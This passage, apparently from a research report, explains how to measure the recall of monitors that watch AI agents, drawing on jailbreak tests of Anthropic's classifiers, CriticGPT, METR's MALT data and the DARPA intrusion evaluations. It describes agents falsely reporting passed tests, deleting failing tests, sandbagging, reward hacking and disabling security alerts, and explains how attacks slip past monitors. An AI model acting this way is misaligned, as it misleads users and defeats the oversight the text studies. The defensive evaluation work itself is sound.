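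On another test set, of 1,278 transcripts in matched pairs, LLMJudge went from having fewer false alarms than StaticGuard to having more. Its false-positive rate was 36.4%, against 18.6% for StaticGuard, and its recall was only 62%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean transcripts came from the same templates they had used to develop the text patterns, which made the set artificially easy for StaticGuard and hard for LLMJudge. This is convincing for StaticGuard, but it doesn't obviously explain why LLMJudge also missed so many more rogue transcripts. At these rates, if 8.1% of transcripts were rogue, LLMJudge's precision would be about 13% instead of 60%, so the 95.4% should not be quoted as a general measure of how well GPT-4.1-mini detects misbehaving agents.

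### Deceptive transcripts and what the model believed

Suppose an agent runs a set of tests, three fail, and it tells the user that everything passed. A developer can make such a transcript by editing the agent's final message, and can prove the message false by comparing it with the recorded test output. Labeling the message deceptive also requires evidence that the agent meant to mislead the user, because it may have misread the output. No such evidence can exist for the edited transcript, because the model didn't write the false message.

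Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples they need to test whether a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and describe three obstacles to labelling it.

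Apparent deception can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be producing a trained response.

Role-play causes a different difficulty. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

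A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Scoring this as lying would mean assuming that Gemini still "knew" its real identity, but the prompt may have replaced that belief.

The following workarounds all help a little. Testing for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent gives more examples, but someone still has to establish that the model knew the statement was false. For current models, a chain of thought that states a plan to mislead is usually enough to label a case as deceptive, but a test set built only from such cases cannot show whether a monitor catches deception that the model never writes out. Training a model to lie may change what it says without giving it any intention to mislead. If researchers instead train a model to hold a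 false belief, they still have to verify that the model holds it. Deception found in ordinary use is more natural but has more possible explanations. A detector developed on simple cases might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without strategic cases to test it on.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation slightly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model had a deceptive motive. In the failed-tests example, a developer could run the agent many times, sometimes telling it that the user will see the full log. If it reports the failures accurately in those runs and conceals them in the others, it probably did not simply misread the results. Agents also provide evidence that chatbots do not, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent says all tests passed and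 then quietly deletes the failing ones, the deletion shows that it had registered the failures. Smith and colleagues see the study of agents that cheat on complex tasks as one promising direction.

For many monitors, the developer can avoid the question of intent. A user needs to know that the tests failed even if the agent misreported them by mistake. The developer can therefore label the case "report contradicts the record", which is provable, and measure recall on that label. The developer should use "deceptive" only for cases with additional evidence about what the model knew. This approach doesn't work for a detector meant to recognise deceptive intent from a model's internal activity, and the argument of Smith and colleagues is strongest for such detectors.

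### What wrong labels do to recall

If 5 of 100 planted cases are actually harmless, a perfect monitor flags only the other 95 and scores 95%, while a useless monitor that flags everything scores 100%.

More generally, let e be the share of planted cases that are harmless, r the monitor's recall on the really bad ones and f the share of the harmless ones that it flags. Then

measured recall = (1 − e)·r + e·f.

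Suppose 5% of the cases planted as bad are actually harmless. If the monitor catches 80% of the bad cases and flags 10% of the harmless ones, its measured recall is 76.5%, which is tolerably close. The same labeling mistakes matter much more for a very good monitor. If it catches 99% of the bad cases and flags none of the harmless ones, its measured recall is about 94%, and its measured miss rate is about six times the true rate. Measured recall can also be too high. If the harmless cases are clumsy failed attacks that the monitor always flags, and it catches only 60% of the working attacks, its measured recall is 62%.

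Errors of this size occur. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the blind rater found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts labeled "harmful", or 9%. If all 105 are harmless, a perfect monitor would score 91% on the full set. Pramod and colleagues excluded the 105 from their timing scores. Some may be bad under a different rule, though, because the rater's instructions excluded harmful drafts that the agent never sent. A company that wants to know when its agent writes a phishing email would count an unsent draft.

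Bad cases hidden among the innocent ones distort the false-positive rate in the same way, and the effect can be larger because that rate is usually small. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of innocent transcripts and 80% of bad ones. If 5 of 1,000 supposedly innocent transcripts are bad, its measured false-positive rate is about 0.5%, five times the true rate.

When a developer discovers label errors, reviewers should recheck every planted case, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. If they recheck only the cases the monitor missed, they remove the harmless cases it left alone but keep the harmless ones it flagged, which still count as catches. Suppose 10 of 100 planted cases are harmless, and the monitor flags 4 of those and 72 of the 90 bad ones. Its true recall is 80%, but after a check of the misses alone, its measured recall is 76 out of 94, or 81%. The bias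 is small here, but it never puts measured recall below true recall.

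## Choosing between human and model authors of attacks

A programmer who knows billing software could have planted the faulty electricity total in the previous section, and so could a language model instructed to sabotage 500 different programs overnight. The choice of author affects measured recall, because a monitor may flag most of one author's attacks and far fewer of the other's.

| | People | Models |
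|---|---|---|
| Variety | Wide across a mixed team, narrow for any one person | Many versions, often of a few ideas |
| Subtlety | High if the author knows the field | Uneven, and lower if the model refuses or struggles |
| Cost per case | Hours of skilled work | Often under a dollar to generate, plus checking |
| Long tasks | Good plans, but long transcripts are tedious to write | Real actions over many steps, but the plan may fail partway |
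| Repeatability | Low, since people learn and tire | Easy to rerun, though the runs differ |
| Renewal when models change | Slow | Fast once the set-up exists |

### Cost, variety and renewal

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that doing this by hand takes skilled people and a lot of time, and that human testers can be inconsistent and can overlook some kinds of attack. People are also limited by what they know, so someone who has spent a career securing websites may never think of sabotaging a statistical analysis.

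*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a paid exercise at Anthropic in which outside testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, and the company paid out $95,000. That is about 42 hours and $840 per report. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), models attacked the same vulnerable computer system 400 times, at about $0.30–0.60 per run. The comparison favours the models, because they attacked a target with a known weakness while the people attacked a strong defence. The developer also has to pay for checking the labels, whether people or models wrote the attacks.

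The same 400 runs show that reliability and variety can conflict. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Those paths may not reflect different ideas, though, and a developer may learn little more about a monitor from 98 routes to the same break-in than from five. *Better Attacks for Better Monitors* lists repetition as one of three problems with model authors. The other two are that models can conceive attacks they can't execute, and that results depend too much on how the model is prompted.

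A developer can check for repetition by counting distinct attack plans instead of transcripts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage (how many of six threat categories the attacks reach) separately from novelty (how far the attacks differ from known examples). A set of attacks could score well on one measure and badly on the other. Human authors also repeat themselves, so the same counts are useful for their attacks.

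Models are easier to rerun than people, but one run per plan is not enough to compare two attackers. The 400-run study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even 30 runs give only about an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, such as success rates of 50% and 86%.

Attacks also need replacing as AI systems improve. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, replayed a saved set of that model's attacks and found that they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. A set that once exposed many failures may therefore come to expose few. A developer with a working attack model can make a new set much faster than a team of people could.

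### Prompted and trained attack policies

A developer can make an attack policy by prompting a model or by training one. Prompting means describing the harm and asking the model to carry it out. This takes little effort, and the developer can change the goal in minutes, but a small change in wording may produce much weaker attacks.

Training means letting a model attempt many attacks and rewarding the ones that succeed. It costs more, but the attacks can be stronger. *GPT-Red* compared its trained model with a prompted frontier model and human testers in the same environments. The trained model had the highest average success rate, well above the humans'. The attacks were prompt injections aimed at an agent, so the result doesn't show that the trained model's attacks would also be harder for a monitor to notice.

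A trained attacker can pursue more than one goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks for new goals described in ordinary language. Other models and automatic detectors judged whether the attacks worked, though the paper says human judges would have been preferable. The judge's accuracy matters even more if its verdicts also serve as the training reward, because a model rewarded for harmless output that the judge mistakes for harmful will learn to produce more of it.

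People also exploit a weak judge. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring testers had mainly exploited the grading method and had not got past the defences. A developer therefore needs the proof of harm described in the previous section whether people or models write the attacks.

### When the attacker refuses or underperforms

A model that won't attack, or attacks badly, makes the monitor look better than it is. Suppose a developer asks a model for 50 crude attacks and 50 careful ones, and the monitor would flag 90% of the crude attacks and 50% of the careful ones. Its recall on all 100 would be 70%. But the model refuses or bungles 40 of the careful attacks. If the developer leaves those out, the monitor flags 50 of the remaining 60, so its measured recall is 83%. If the developer instead reports the share of all 100 runs that ended without undetected harm, the 40 failures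 count as successes for the monitor and the figure rises to 90%.

An AI system that was actually pursuing the harm would not refuse, so 70% is the more useful figure. Underperformance is harder to spot than refusal because a half-finished or clumsy attack still looks like an attack. The developer should record how many attacks of each planned kind the model attempted and how many it completed. If the completion rate for careful attacks is low, the recall figure is probably too high.

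Sharma and colleagues dealt with refusals by generating synthetic data with a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and filtering out any refusals that remained. For their test set, they also discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filtering removes bad labels but doesn't supply the attacks that the model couldn't write. In the example above, discarding the 40 failures still leaves measured recall at 83%. The developer has to replace the failed attacks, using either a more capable attack policy or human work.

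Human attacks need the same filter. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts, only about 16% drew a harmful answer even from the helpful-only model, and 0.5% did with the full set of safeguards in place. So roughly 3% of the prompts that could have worked got through. Reporting that the safeguards stopped 99.5% of attacks would overstate their effect, because about 84% of the prompts would have failed anyway.

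### CriticGPT and hand-inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared planted bugs with natural ones before most of the work on monitoring agents was done. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs by hand and explained each one as if they had found it in a review. Raters could then check a critique against the explanation instead of finding the bug themselves.

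McAleese and colleagues tested critics on some of these inserted bugs and on natural errors, meaning faults in ChatGPT's code that an earlier reviewer had pointed out. Raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on natural errors.

These are preferences between critiques, not recall, so the gap doesn't prove that CriticGPT missed more of the natural errors. The natural errors were easier for people to find, because somebody had already found each of them, and stronger human critiques would narrow CriticGPT's margin even if its own critiques were just as good. However, CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them, which is evidence of a real weakness. A monitor that a company develops on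 one author's attacks could similarly miss the types of attack that author rarely writes.

The contractors could try their bugs on a critic as they worked. McAleese and colleagues asked them to confirm that the critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but the request made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Selecting cases this way also lowers measured recall. Suppose half of an author's bugs are easy, with a 99% chance of being caught on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Recall across all the bugs is 79.5%. If the author keeps only bugs that the critic misses at least once in three independent attempts, 96% of the remaining bugs are hard and recall on a fresh attempt is 61%. As with Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode, a developer should not present this result as the monitor's overall recall.

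McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which might then resemble natural errors more closely, but left that for later work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of safeguards that monitor chatbot conversations, with both model-generated attacks and human testers. The classifiers read the user's messages and the model's answers, and block exchanges that appear to involve dangerous weapons. Attackers look for a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field.

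Sharma and colleagues tested the first generation. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of a public demo. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. In the table, "serious weakness" means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Source of the attacks | Result |
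|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 183 active paid testers, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 2025 improved version | 10,000 model-generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| 2025 public demo | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| 2026 two-stage system | Paid testers, 569,000 attempts | Five serious weaknesses, no universal jailbreak |
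| 2026 final version | Paid testers, 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |

The first two rows can't be compared directly. The prototype that withstood the paid testers was so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The 10,000 prompts also drew on human work, since Sharma and colleagues built their test attacks partly from published strategies and their own testers' findings.

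The 4.4% is the share of a fixed set of prompts that worked. The demo tested whether anyone could get through if they were free to learn from their failures, and one person did, which an average over fixed prompts can hide. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a demo that ended then would have recorded nobody getting through. The grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, which made their task easier.

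Human testing also has limits. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore shows only that particular testers did not find one in the time they spent.

The final version had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per attempt, but one case in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000. At that rate, the final version would be expected to have 3.7, with about a 12% chance of one or none. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that people and automated attackers differ greatly in the cost and number of their attempts, which is another reason for caution about all such comparisons.

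Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, instead of using model-written prompts, to make their test repeatable. Replaying makes it easy to compare several designs on identical attacks. Sharma and colleagues also replayed old attacks against their improved classifiers, but warned that the results might not be fully representative because the testers had not been targeting that system.

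People can also find faults outside the monitor. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic traced one reported and apparently universal jailbreak to a deployment error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A test that scored only the classifier's verdicts would have counted that text as caught.

### Human plans carried out by models

In the mixed method, people decide what the attacks should be and models carry them out as hidden side tasks. For the electricity program, a person would specify the harm, and a model would make the change while doing the ordinary task.

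Human experts can plan the attacks and have a model carry them out. Several experts can cover a list of harms, while one model might cover only a few of them, and nobody has to write a 200-step transcript by hand. The developer can also check each run against its plan to see which attacks the model failed to carry out. *Better Attacks for Better Monitors* reports that a leading monitor's safety score was 27 percentage points lower on refined attacks from human plans than on attacks that models had devised.

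If the attack model can complete only the simplest plans, the finished set of attacks will be too easy to catch, even when humans write the plans. The developer then needs either a better model or people to do the hardest parts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Running a few attack plans hundreds of times gives a precise measurement of the monitor on those plans but little information about how it performs on others. It is still tempting to buy only a few plans, because each further run of an existing plan costs little.

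Let B be the variance in recall between plans, W the average variance between runs of the same plan, k the number of plans and m the number of runs of each. The variance of the recall estimate is then approximately

B/k + W/(k·m).

If a plan costs P and a run costs R, including the label check, the most efficient number of runs per plan is

m = √[(P/R) × (W/B)].

With invented but plausible values of P = $200, R = $8, B = 0.06 and W = 0.10, m is about 6. A budget of $20,000 then buys 80 plans with six runs each, and the standard error of recall is about 3 percentage points. The same money would buy 20 plans with 100 runs each, which would produce four times as many transcripts but a standard error of 5.5 points.

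A reasonable rule is to keep about a fifth of the budget for people to attack the finished monitor directly, and to spend the rest on many attack plans written by people, which models carry out a few times each. Attacks devised by models are best used first, to find obvious faults cheaply before the experts start. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a similar order at Scale AI, a company that tests other firms' agents. Scale AI's team writes out around 15 categories of harm, runs automated prompts and then brings in human testers.

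As with levels of severity, the developer should report recall separately for human-devised and model-devised attacks. If the monitor flags a larger share of the model-devised attacks, adding more of them, which are easy to produce, would raise the combined recall even if the monitor stayed the same.

The formula is standard sampling theory, but the case for human plans depends mainly on the 27-point difference. That difference comes from a single setting, and some of it may be due to refinement of the attacks rather than to who planned them. The case for direct human attacks depends on the jailbreaks that people found in Anthropic's classifiers, which guard chatbots rather than agents. None of these studies compared ways of splitting a budget, so the one-fifth share is a judgement call. A developer can improve on it by running a pilot with perhaps 20 human plans and 20 model-devised ones,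 using the same monitor and threshold. If recall is much lower on the human plans, they are worth their price. If recall is similar, 20 plans of each can't rule out a moderate difference, but the developer has some reason to move money towards model-devised plans and repeat the comparison on a larger set.

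## Testing whether synthetic attacks resemble real ones

Whether people or models write the synthetic attacks, recall on them is informative only if the monitor would respond to real attacks in roughly the same way. GovAI therefore recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned AI might attempt. But hardly any real cases of the most serious attacks exist for comparison.

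### What has to match

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of bad transcripts in which the agent writes down its plan to do harm, and 50% of those in which it doesn't. If 80% of the planted cases contain a written plan, recall on them is 86%. If only 20% of real cases contain one, recall on real cases is 59%.

More generally, let z stand for everything in a transcript that affects the monitor's verdict, and g(z) for the chance that the monitor flags a bad transcript with those features. Then

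recall on planted cases − recall on real cases = Σ [P(z | planted) − P(z | real)] · g(z).

The gap between the monitor's catch rates on planted and real cases is close to zero if the features the monitor uses are about as frequent in both. It could also be zero by luck, if differences that make planted cases easier to catch cancel out those that make them harder, but it isn't safe to assume this.

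Planted cases have to match real ones in how features combine, as well as in how often each feature appears. For example, a monitor might flag a transcript only if the agent both opens a password file and connects to an outside server. If half of the planted cases contain both actions and half contain neither, the monitor's recall on them is 50%. If each action is just as common in the real cases but the two never occur in the same transcript, its recall on those is zero.

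Planted cases need to resemble real attacks in the ways that affect whether the monitor flags them, and these may differ from what a person notices. If every planted case takes place at a company with an obviously invented name, a reader will notice at once, but the name doesn't matter if the monitor flags the same cases whatever the company is called. A reader could easily overlook that the harmful command always comes near the end of the planted transcripts. Yet the monitor might be better at catching harm there, in which case the test would overstate how much it catches when real attacks place the command elsewhere.

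Whether planted cases are representative depends on what the monitor uses, so the same set can be representative for one monitor and not for another. Artificial-sounding reasoning doesn't affect a monitor that reads only the agent's actions, but it could change the verdicts of one that also reads the reasoning. A developer who changes the monitor should therefore repeat the checks below.

### Training a classifier to spot the planted cases

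One check is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell planted bad transcripts from real bad ones. The developer trains it on some transcripts and tests it on others from different attack families, so that it can't succeed by memorizing a template. With equal numbers of planted and real cases, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The accuracy limits how far apart the two recall figures can be, because the monitor can itself serve as a crude classifier. In the first example it flags 86% of planted cases and 59% of real ones. Someone who guessed "planted" for every flagged transcript and "real" for the rest would be right about 86% of the planted cases and 41% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 63.5%. The best possible classifier must do at least as well, so if A is its accuracy,

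|recall on planted cases − recall on real cases| ≤ 2A − 1.

An accuracy of 55% would limit the gap to 10 points, and 75% would limit it to 50. But the formula holds only for the best possible classifier, and the developer has only the one they trained. A score near 50% may just mean that the classifier is weak.

Planted cases may be useful even if a classifier can easily tell them from real ones, since the classifier may have used a feature the monitor ignores. The developer can test this by changing the feature and running the monitor again. For example, if the classifier relied on tidy file names, the developer can replace them with messy ones. If the monitor's verdicts stay the same, the tidy names didn't affect them.

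The main obstacle is the shortage of real bad cases. With 20 real transcripts and 20 planted ones, an accuracy of 50% at telling them apart has a margin of error of about 15 points. The true accuracy could therefore be 65%, and the monitor's recall on the two groups could differ by 30 points. The developer can partly make up for the shortage by comparing the benign twins with real innocent transcripts, which are plentiful. This can expose traces of how the developer made the transcripts, such as empty tool outputs, but it can't show whether the harm is realistic, because neither group contains any.

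### Blind review by experts

People who regularly read agent transcripts can do a similar test. The developer mixes planted and real transcripts, removes the labels and asks each reviewer to identify the planted ones. Reviewers should write down their reasons before they learn the answers. A reason such as "No real user writes instructions this complete" helps the developer fix the planted transcripts more than a score of 70% does.

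Reviewers can overlook patterns that a model picks up easily, such as a phrase that occurs slightly too often across hundreds of transcripts. They also have little experience of real attacks. An engineer who has read thousands of ordinary transcripts and three incident reports can tell whether ordinary work looks right, but can only guess what deliberate sabotage by an AI agent would look like. If the planted attacks match that guess, reviewers will approve them even if real attacks look different.

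### Comparison with recorded incidents

A developer can also list the features of known incidents and count how many planted cases share them. These features might include whether the agent wrote down a plan, how many actions it took to cause the harm, and whether it tried to hide the harm.

Real incidents can reveal kinds of misconduct that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. OpenAI disclosed one in which a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent applied this instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. Planted cases would not include this kind of misconduct if every agent in them had a hostile goal.

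Real cases of minor misconduct are easier to find in quantity than real cases of sabotage. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) evaluated 8,600 real transcripts from the public dataset SWE-chat to measure how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. Cases found this way could show whether planted examples of minor misconduct are realistic, but not whether planted sabotage is.

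Known incidents, such as those employees happen to report, may be easier to catch than undiscovered ones. If the monitor itself found most of the known incidents, planted cases modelled on them will make its recall look better than it is.

### Comparing how monitors rank

If a developer has several monitors and some natural cases, meaning misconduct that nobody staged, they can check whether the monitors finish in the same order on both sets:

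| Monitor | Recall on planted cases | Recall on natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 51% |
| C | 74% | 30% |

In this invented example, the planted cases correctly identify A as the best monitor, but the 95% recall figure greatly overstates how much real misconduct it catches. Agreement in ranking supports using planted cases to choose a monitor, but not to estimate its recall on real misconduct.

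Three monitors are also too few to prove much, because two unrelated rankings of three would agree completely one time in six. With five monitors, the chance is one in 120. There must also be many natural cases, or the ranking on them will be partly noise. If all the monitors share a blind spot, their rankings on the two sets may match even though they all miss the same real attacks.

### Artificial and real faults in software

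Software engineers can compare planted and real cases directly, because programs contain plenty of known faults. To judge a program's tests, they make many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". These copies are called mutants, and the mutation score is the percentage of them that the tests detect.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept the 357 faults they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. They also generated 230,000 mutants.

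For each real fault, the study compared pairs of test suites that differed by one added or improved test, which allowed the second suite to catch the fault that the first missed. If mutants (deliberately planted faults) are good substitutes for real faults, the second suite should also catch more mutants, and it did for 73% of the real faults.

Part of this agreement arises because a new test often runs code that the old tests never reached, so it catches more faults of every sort. The mutation score rose in 94% of the pairs in which the better suite ran more of the code, but in only 59% of the other pairs. Comparisons of monitors have the same problem. A monitor that reads whole transcripts will probably catch more of both the planted and the natural cases than one that reads only half of each transcript, but that agreement is weak evidence that the planted cases are realistic.

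For the other 95 faults, the tests that caught them caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues read through all 95 and concluded that better versions of the existing kinds of mutant would have covered 25, and new kinds another 7. For the remaining 63, they saw no obvious kind of mutant that would work. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm and had to change or rewrite it, which no small edit can imitate. Similarly, a developer who plants only one-line sabotage cannot learn whether the monitor would notice an agent choosing a plausible but unsuitable method for the whole task.

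In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used automatic tools to produce 35,141 test suites. For 194 real faults, they had both suites that caught the fault and suites that missed it. They compared mutation scores using only the code that both suites ran, and the suites that caught the fault scored significantly higher for 182 of the 194. This is good evidence that mutation scores can be used to tell which of two test suites is better. It doesn't mean that a suite with a mutation score of 80% catches 80% of real faults, and Just and colleagues don't interpret the scores that way. The real faults were also ones developers had already found and fixed, which may differ from faults nobody has noticed.

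Earlier studies had disagreed about whether mutants resemble real faults. Andrews, Briand and Labiche's *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005) found that they did, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. As Just and colleagues point out, only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults, and it had fewer than 6,000 lines. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation on the same program. The choice of tool may therefore have decided the result, which is a reason to test a monitor on planted cases from more than one generator.

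Evidence for one use of mutants doesn't automatically extend to others. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) covers methods for running the most useful tests first. Researchers had increasingly evaluated these methods on mutants, but four years after the study by Just and colleagues, it was still unclear how well those results represented performance on real faults.

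### The DARPA intrusion tests

An intrusion detection system watches computers or network traffic for signs of a break-in, so it does much the same job as a monitor for AI agents. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Real traffic raised privacy problems and real intrusion data was sensitive, so the laboratory generated the attacks and the innocent traffic around them, imitating the network traffic of an Air Force base.

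McHugh (2000) argued in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory had not shown that either the attacks or the innocent traffic was realistic in the ways that mattered. He held that both should affect the detectors as their real counterparts would, which extends the condition at the start of this section to false alarms.

The laboratory said its innocent traffic resembled traffic at real bases. As far as McHugh could tell, it had compared things like the words in emails and how often people used various programs. Nobody had published evidence that the detectors would raise false alarms about as often on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks are full of odd but harmless data, such as sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and he found no sign that the laboratory had included any. He also estimated that the simulated base, supposedly with hundreds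 of workstations, produced only tens of kilobits of traffic per second on most days. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

The attacks had similar problems. The laboratory inserted about 300 into ten weeks of data. Only 64 were probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, although probes were by far the most common attacks that people reported in practice. Most attacks in the test phase targeted a handful of machines. McHugh noted that a team could easily have improved its results by setting its detector to watch only those machines, though he didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

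McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it didn't affect the outcome, and that a small pilot study is a common way to do so. He did not prove that these faults changed the results. A company that publishes a monitor's recall on synthetic attacks should have the same burden of proof, because outsiders usually can't access the cases or the real traffic.

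Later evidence supported him. In *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. They found artefacts in the simulation that could let a detector recognise some new attacks with unrealistically few false alarms. When they mixed real traffic into the data, the five detection methods they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

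Their remedy also works for AI monitors, and it is another reason to plant attacks in real transcripts instead of inventing whole ones. A developer can copy their other check by reading the monitor's explanations for its flags. If a monitor flags data theft because "the company appears to be fictional", it has caught the planted case but might miss a real theft. But a model's explanation may not be the true cause of its verdict, so a sensible explanation is weaker evidence than an odd one.

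### Clear-cut patients in medical studies

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they test a new diagnostic method. The easy test compares patients who certainly have the disease with healthy volunteers, but doctors will use the method on people whose symptoms haven't been diagnosed yet.

A study of a diagnostic test will overstate the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) if all the patients have advanced disease, because early cases are usually harder to detect. It can also understate the false-positive rate if the comparison group is healthy volunteers, because they lack other illnesses that might cause false positives. Similarly, testing a monitor on blatant data thefts planted among short, tidy innocent transcripts would overstate its recall and understate its false-positive rate.

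In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests to measure how much design flaws change reported accuracy. They concluded that flawed studies may overestimate accuracy, particularly if their patients are unrepresentative.

They expressed the effects with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error:

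[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate].

A test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Lijmer's team found that this ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies that didn't describe the population they had tested. It was 1.3 times as high in studies where the people who established the true diagnosis knew the new test's result, though that estimate was uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9). A factor of 1.4 would raise the reported sensitivity from 80% to about 85% if the false-positive rate stayed the same.

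Tests of AI monitors can have both flaws. A company might publish recall without saying how it made the planted cases, or its reviewers might see the monitor's verdict before deciding whether a transcript is bad.

A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, found consistent evidence that using separate groups of patients and controls affects a test's measured accuracy. Disease severity also had an effect. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than the false-positive rate. If monitors behave like medical tests in this respect, unrepresentative planted cases are more likely to distort recall, which is the same measure as sensitivity, than the false-positive rate.

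### Natural and prompted misbehaviour in MALT

METR's *MALT* (2025) is one of the few public collections with both natural and staged misbehaviour by AI agents. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR had begun to use monitors in its own evaluations and built the collection because it had no reliably labelled cases to test them on.

The natural cases include 103 runs of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by breaking the rules of a task. METR found them by searching for keywords, investigating suspicious scores and using models to help sort transcripts. People then reviewed each one. The staged cases are 1,505 runs in which METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave. Most involve sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Another 1,014 runs are innocent ones that people checked.

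At first, the agent in the staged runs often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, which revealed that the runs were staged. METR had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite those remarks, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR also had the reasoning from natural runs edited in the same way, so that the editing itself would not reveal which runs were staged. Reviewers checked a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits.

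METR then had various models score the transcripts from 0 to 10. The best results were:

| Behaviour | Source of the bad cases | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Natural | 0.96 | 87% |
| Sandbagging | Almost all staged | 0.91 | 78% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half.

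The two rows contain different behaviours by different models, so the nine-point gap between them doesn't show that staged cases are harder to catch than natural ones. Cheating usually leaves evidence in the code, whereas an agent that sandbags may leave none outside its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitor, detection of sandbagging got meaningfully worse but detection of reward hacking hardly changed, although few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. The sandbagging group also combines several behaviours. Of its 1,505 staged runs, 445 were sabotage, 419 were refusals, and in 268 the agent only reasoned about matters such as whether it was being tested.

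A fair comparison would need natural and staged examples of the same behaviour by the same model. To get them, METR searched its existing runs for natural sandbagging, but found no severe cases, only milder ones such as agents giving up early. It also prompted models to cheat, which "did not work very well". Even with 100 examples of each, the difference in recall would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if recall were near 80%.

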